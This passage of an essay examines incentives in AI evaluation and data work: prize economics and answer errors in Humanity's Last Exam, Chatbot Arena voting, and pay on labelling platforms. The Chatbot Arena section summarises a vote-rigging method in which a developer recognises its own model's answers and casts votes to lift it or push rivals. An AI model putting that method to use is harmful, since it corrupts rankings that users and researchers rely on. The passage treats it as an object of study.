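When the prize pool is fixed, the average prize money per entry falls as entries increase. With 70,000 attempts, the average was about $7 per attempt, or $38 for each question that reached review. Twice as many entries would have halved both figures without increasing the organisers' spending on prizes. Experts who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would be unlikely to write difficult questions for those averages, so many must have expected to do better than average or wanted something besides money.

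Sharing co-authorship among a thousand people makes each name less prominent, but accepting another writer takes no money from the rest. Co-authorship does little to encourage a second question, though, because one accepted question is enough to earn it. The cash gave people who had already qualified a reason to write more.

Reviewing costs grow with the number of entries, but the prizes don't. Reviewers did not have to check a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Even at five minutes each, reading 13,000 questions once would take almost 1,100 hours.

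The bigger problem was that the first test favoured questions with wrong official answers. A question can defeat an AI model because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong, and the website had no way to distinguish the two. If only 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, and models never matched them, those 3,500 questions would have made up 27 percent of the 13,000 that went to review.

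FutureHouse, a research organisation, later checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with an AI research tool and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the rest depended on interpretation. He attributes the errors to the rule that the models had to get each question wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

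Phan and colleagues found in their own checks that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers, and with about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25 percent if one expert's disagreement is enough to flag a question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

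Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, approving 668 questions as released, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up almost three quarters of the exam, but not all of them had wrong answers, since the team also repaired ambiguous questions and set aside any they couldn't settle. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, about a quarter of the questions had such an error, which is close to FutureHouse's estimate.

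Scale AI later offered a bounty to anyone who reported a major error, with priority for the first person to report it. This gives people a reason to report obvious errors quickly but less reason to spend days on a subtle one that somebody else might report first. A requester could also hold back part of each writer's prize until independent experts had confirmed the answer, so that writers would no longer earn as much for a question with a wrong answer as for a hard one.

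Automation may replace some of this work. *EternalMath* (2026) describes a way to turn recent theorems into test questions whose answers a program can verify, so people only have to audit the results. This method suits mathematics better than subjects where experts dispute the answers.

### Ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using votes from unpaid visitors. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then updates both models' ratings, as in chess. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), the site had more than 190 models and around 1.7 million votes in its published records.

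Voters receive two free answers to a question of their choice, but nothing extra for reading them carefully. One honest vote barely affects the ranking, so careful voters each put in effort for a benefit that everyone shares. The share of voters who read carefully is unknown. If half of voters clicked at random, a model that careful voters preferred 60 percent of the time would win only 55 percent of its votes, and its lead over the other model would shrink from about 70 rating points to 35.

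Model developers have a much stronger reason to vote, because a high rank is good publicity. A developer can recognise its own model's answers by a hidden watermark or with a program trained to identify them. However, only about 1 percent of comparisons involve any given model, so a developer would have to go through about 20,000 comparisons to cast 200 votes for its own. The vote-rigging study describes a faster method, in which the developer votes in every comparison and uses the ones between other models to push rivals up or down. In simulations based on the real votes, a few hundred dishonest votes improved a model's rank.

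A few hundred votes can matter because the ratings are close together. With 1.7 million votes and 190 models, the average model has taken part in about 18,000 comparisons. If it won half of them, 200 extra wins would raise its rating by almost 4 points, enough to overtake a model 3 points ahead. With ten times as many honest votes, the same 200 would add only 0.4 points. Extra participants therefore reduce a cheat's influence here, rather than reducing everyone's pay as they do when a reward is shared.

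### What labelling platforms pay

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys that rate. 凤凰网 describes an unemployed content marketer who saw copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares 3,988 roles open on 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI offered the most, at $300 an hour, and Volga Partners the least, at $24. Some of that gap probably reflects different jobs within a broad category, and well-paid platforms may accept few applicants.

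An advertised rate is also a poor guide to what people earn in a month. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. For her next project, she had an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time spent waiting for work and unpaid training among the workers' problems. Someone who is available for 40 hours a week at $45 an hour but gets 10 hours of work earns $11.25 per hour of availability.

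Extra workers can therefore reduce each person's earnings even if the advertised rate stays the same, as they can for people who rent out graphics cards. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates, many of whom may have few better offers. If so, platforms could lower their rates and still find workers, but rates advertised on a single date can't show whether they have. Tracking one platform's pay for the same task as its workforce grew would provide better evidence.

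Some researchers have proposed paying for data according to the accuracy of the model trained on it. Liu, Cai and colleagues consider this infeasible for large language models because companies mix data from many people and from other AI models. Suppose 200 workers each supply 500 labels. Removing one worker's labels shrinks the dataset by half a percent, and the effect on the model may be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. Measuring everyone's contribution this way would also take 200 extra runs.

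Paying the whole group for the result is easier but brings back free riding, because if 200 workers split the payment equally, each would receive only half a percent of the value their own care adds.
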